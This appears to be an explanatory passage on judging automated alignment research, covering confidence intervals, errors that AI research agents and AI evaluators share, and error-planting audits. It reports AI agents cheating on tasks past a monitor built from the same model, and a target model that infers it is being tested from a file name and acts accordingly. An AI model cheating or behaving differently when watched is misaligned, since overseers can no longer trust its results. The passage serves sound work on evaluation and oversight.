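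After the experiment, the confidence interval matters more than whether the result is significant. Suppose the new model shows an effect of 5 points with a standard error of 4. The 95% interval runs from −3 to 13, which includes both zero and the original 12-point effect, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the finding failed to transfer. If the effect were instead 1 point with a standard error of 1.5, the interval would run from −2 to 4, which would rule out a useful effect if the tester needs at least 5 points.

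For weak-to-strong methods, the strength of the evidence also depends on the size of the gap between teacher and ceiling. Suppose a method originally recovered 0.78 of the gap and then gained 0.5 points on a new model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4. If the standard error is 1 point, the interval is −1.5 to 2.5 points. With a gap of 10 points, the method recovered at most 0.25 of it, which is clearly worse than before. With a gap of 3 points, it could have recovered up to 0.82, so it might work as well as it did originally.

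### Errors that researchers and evaluators share

The calculations so far assume that a test measures what it is supposed to. If every test has the same flaw, running more of them won't help. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, someone who treats them as independent will greatly underestimate the risk.

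Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 20% chance of missing a real problem. If the papers are independent, the chance that ten of them all miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they share an assumption that hides the problem, the chance that all ten miss it is at least one in twenty.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because the agents have the same weights, training data and training process. They also expect mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file scheming_test.py, for example, and so reveal to the target model that it is being tested. Running that script on ten more models could produce ten more reassuring results, because all ten could read the file name. Together, those results would provide little more evidence of transfer than a single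 result, because they all depend on the same script.

An evaluator agent doesn't solve this if it misses the same things as the research agent. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for the research agents, for the monitor that approved their code and for the final review of suspected cheating. They found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, but the true figure may be higher, because all three roles could miss any kind of cheating that the model doesn't recognize.

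Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that research on well-known alignment failures is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works and an agent can't succeed just by persuading a human reviewer. This is a good argument about whether a score improved, but it doesn't settle the wider judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, such as how far the result extends. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

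Ecologists developed a method for counting animals that can also estimate how many errors two reviewers both miss. Judging from Bai and colleagues' charts, the evaluator found 85 reproducibility problems, the human experts found 42, and 33 were on both lists. If the evaluator and the experts worked independently and every reported problem was real, the total would be about 85 × 42 ÷ 33 = 108. Together they found 94, so both missed about 14. If some problems are hard for humans and AI alike, the lists overlap more than independence would predict, and the true number missed is higher. Only one generalizability problem was on both lists, which is too few for a useful estimate.

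Planting known errors gives a more reliable answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to catch them with the help of agents. Suppose the organizers plant 100 false claims of transfer, of which human reviewers miss 30 and an evaluator agent misses 20. If their misses were independent, about six claims would escape both, and adding the agent would cut the number of undetected errors by four fifths. If 15 claims escape both, adding the agent only halves that number.
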